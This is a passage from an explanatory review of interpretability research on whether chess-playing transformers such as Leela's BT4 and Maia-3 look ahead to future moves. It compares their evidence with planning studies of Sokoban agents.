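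*Chessformer* puts more weight on the differences between the architectures. It says DeepMind's network uses a position encoding that treats the board as a line of squares, which weakens attention between opposite corners even though they share a diagonal. Ruoss and colleagues describe the encodings as learned, so they don't necessarily have this fault. Either way, the mechanism found in Leela may not carry over to DeepMind's network.

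### Newer Leela networks

Jenner and colleagues noted in 2024 that two newer Leela networks, BT3 and BT4, were stronger than the one they studied. Most of what the Leela developers have published about the newer designs concerns playing strength. Ruoss and colleagues summarise the comparison in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* as showing that Leela-style transformers outperform Ruoss and colleagues' own models of similar size with less computation. *Chessformer* reports that its architecture added more than 100 rating points to the Leela engine.

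*Chessformer* also gives an example of attention that combines two kinds of information. For a white rook on c1, one component of the attention picks out important pieces, while another, which serves the same function as smolgen, picks out squares a rook's move away. Together they pick out a pinned black knight on c5. This resembles the piece-movement heads in the older network, but the rook is already on c1, and the corresponding test for look-ahead would need a position where the rook has yet to move there.

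*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* analyses BT4, which has 15 layers, 32 attention heads in each layer and 1,024 numbers for each square. For every attention and feed-forward module, the researchers trained a substitute made of 16,384 simple units called *features*, about 30 of which are active on any square. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "an enemy knight stands here". The researchers then switched off features one at a time and measured how the probability of a chosen move changed. They linked the influential features that strongly affected one another in a diagram they call a reasoning pathway.

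One diagram covers the same combination as the running example, and BT4 finds the sacrifice. Its pathway includes a group of rook-attack features on h4, and features in the last layer carry information from h4 to g6. L12H12 provides a similar route in the older network, although it acts two layers earlier. The pathway also includes a feature on g6 indicating that the h7 pawn guards that square. This could be a sign of the opponent's reply, of which the patching experiments found little trace, but the feature may represent only that the pawn guards g6 now, not that it will capture there.

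Another pathway appears in a position where the opponent's queen and rook threaten mate on h7, and BT4 moves a knight to a square from which it can defend h7. One feature stores on h7 the information that the knight can defend that square, and a feature in the last layer carries this information to the square where the knight will land. This defensive example is a useful addition to the Leela evidence, which is strongest for sacrifices. In a third position, BT4 gives a probability of 42.7% to a knight sacrifice on e5 that a player rated above 2100 might miss, and the researchers find features connected with a later queen check on f7.

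These examples suggest that BT4 also sends information from the squares of later moves to the current move's square. But each example is a single position, with no averages over a set of puzzles and no controls on other squares, and interpreting it depends on the names the researchers give to features. The substitutes also copy the modules they replace imperfectly, explaining more than 60% of the variance in their outputs, so the diagrams leave out some of the computation. The pattern-recognition objection applies here too.

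The paper's most detailed case concerns a mate in one, so it can't test look-ahead. White can mate by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8% and prefers a pawn capture at 35.8%. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raises the mating move's probability to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that detects the pawn raises it to 90.6%. The researchers trace the error to an exaggerated concern for defence. This resembles the caution that Sandmann and colleagues blame for forgotten puzzles, but the evidence here comes from a single position.

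The study also bears on whether BT4 compares lines. For each position in a larger set, it identified the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. The two sets of features overlapped by only 7.05% on average, and by 8.39% when the moves were close in probability. This agrees with the finding in the older network that L12H12 handles two lines separately. However, part of the separation follows from the policy head, which scores each move from just two squares. And if only a few features compared the moves, they would barely change the overlap between sets of 100.

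BT4's results on mating puzzles get worse as the mates get longer:

| Mate in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without search | 99.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 70.7% |

The older network showed the opposite trend on p.b.'s composed problems, solving longer mates more often. The decline on Lichess puzzles would be expected from a network with a limited horizon, but also from a pattern recogniser, because long combinations are more varied and any single pattern is rarer.

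Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks. These networks have 10 or 15 layers and 256 to 768 numbers per square, so BT4 isn't one of them. Sandmann and colleagues didn't repeat the patching, ablation and probing experiments on these four, so their check shows that reversals are common in Leela networks but not that look-ahead is.

### Does a stronger player setting mean deeper look-ahead?

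Maia-3 takes the rating of the player it imitates as an input, so the same weights can play like a beginner or an expert. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used this to study where in the network the computation for a move takes place. Litman removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn and recorded how much the move's logit changed. If $m_\ell$ is the total size of the changes for the heads in layer $\ell$, the average depth of the computation is

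$$D=\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}.$$

Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved this average 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks that attack the king and queen, and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. The computation for quiet moves and even blunders also moved deeper, but by less.

Maia-3's computation shifts to deeper layers when it imitates better players, but this doesn't show that it looks further ahead, as Litman notes human players do when they gain expertise. For solutions to Lichess puzzles, Litman measured how much further the computation shifted than it did for the best alternative move. The extra shift didn't increase with the length of the mate. It was 0.154 layers for mates in one, 0.098 for mates in two and 0.115 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. For sacrifices, it was indistinguishable from zero.

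This doesn't count against look-ahead in Maia-3 either. In Leela's network, L12H12 carries information from both the third and the fifth move, so a longer line needn't involve deeper layers. Removing a whole head also doesn't show which square's information mattered. Patching would show that, but forks would be an awkward first test. The knight check wins the queen on the third ply, so the third move's target is the queen's square. That square already matters because the knight attacks it as soon as it lands.

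### Models that write moves or future positions

Chess-GPT's input is a list of moves with no board, so the model has to infer where the pieces are. Karvonen found that a probe could read the position from the model's activations, and that editing this representation of the board changed which moves the model produced. Karvonen also found a representation of the players' skill and could make the model play better or worse by changing it.

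In one respect, these interventions are more convincing than most of those on Leela, because the experimenter replaces one specific fact with another and the model's moves change to match. But that fact is about the current board, and any model that plays legal moves needs to represent where the pieces are, even if it chooses its moves by simple heuristics. If the model keeps generating moves, it will also produce the opponent's reply and then its own next move. That doesn't show that it used the third move to choose the first, since it generates the first move before the other two.

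The models of Schultz and colleagues and of Ye and colleagues learned to generate future positions, so researchers don't need a probe to find them. The open question is whether the chosen move depends on those positions, since a model could write out a sensible tree and still choose its move by a heuristic. An experimenter could test this by changing a generated position, for instance by adding a piece that blocks the rook's mate, and checking whether the model still plays the knight sacrifice. Even a clear result would provide little evidence about Leela, because it would show that a network can use look-ahead when its training requires it, whereas the claim about Leela is that look-ahead arose without that requirement.

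### Changing a plan in Sokoban

A more useful comparison is Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes around a grid onto marked squares but can't pull them. Researchers have studied recurrent networks that learned Sokoban from rewards alone, with no search in play or training. A recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly and carries its internal state from one step to the next, so it can keep a plan and extend it.

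Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict from the network's state, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Together, the predictions trace a route across the grid. In levels with a short route and a longer one, the researchers then added vectors from the probes to the network's state to mark the short route as unused and the start of the longer one as part of the plan. The agent often took the longer route.

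This is stronger evidence than a fall in the correct move's odds. Many kinds of damage can make a good move less likely, including damage to information unrelated to planning, but damage is much less likely to produce a particular coherent alternative several steps long. An agent that chose among four directions at random would follow a given ten-step route about once in a million attempts ($4^{10}\approx1{,}050{,}000$). A trained agent isn't random, and in a level with only two routes, suppressing one favours the other. But the edit used vectors that represent future steps, and the agent then took those steps, which links the probe's readings to the agent's behaviour.

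Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the mechanism of a Sokoban network in more detail. They describe activations that hold a path and weights that extend it from square to square. In a level that the network failed to solve, the plan faded before it reached far enough. When the researchers adjusted the weights, the plan activations travelled farther without fading and the network solved the level. Correctly predicting how to repair a failure is a harder test of an account of the mechanism than predicting only how to cause one.

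The closest result in chess is the steering experiment by Sandmann and colleagues, which recovers most forgotten solutions. But the steering reduces a general preference for safety and contains no information about any particular future move. Jenner's group had no result from adding a future move to the activations. Work on Sokoban shows that such an experiment is possible, at least in a game without an opponent and in a network that can revise its plan over many steps.

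### How far the result extends beyond one network

Outside the network that Jenner and colleagues studied, the BT4 pathways are the only direct evidence that a searchless chess transformer uses information about future moves. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* also cites work by Schut and colleagues on AlphaZero as evidence of look-ahead over a few steps. Sandmann and colleagues describe that work as concept discovery, and because AlphaZero's network is convolutional, the work doesn't establish whether transformers look ahead. No published study seems to have repeated the square patching, the single-weight ablation or the third-move probe on a large set of puzzles in BT4, DeepMind's network, Maia-3 or Chess-GPT.

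Even a full replication in BT4 would not show how general the mechanism is, because BT4 is so similar to the older network. Both represent the board as 64 squares, score each move from its source and target squares, and learned from the results of Leela's tree search. Any of these could explain why information about future moves collects on target squares. DeepMind's network has no policy head that scores moves this way, and Maia-3 has one but learned from human moves, so the Leela result can't be assumed to hold for either.
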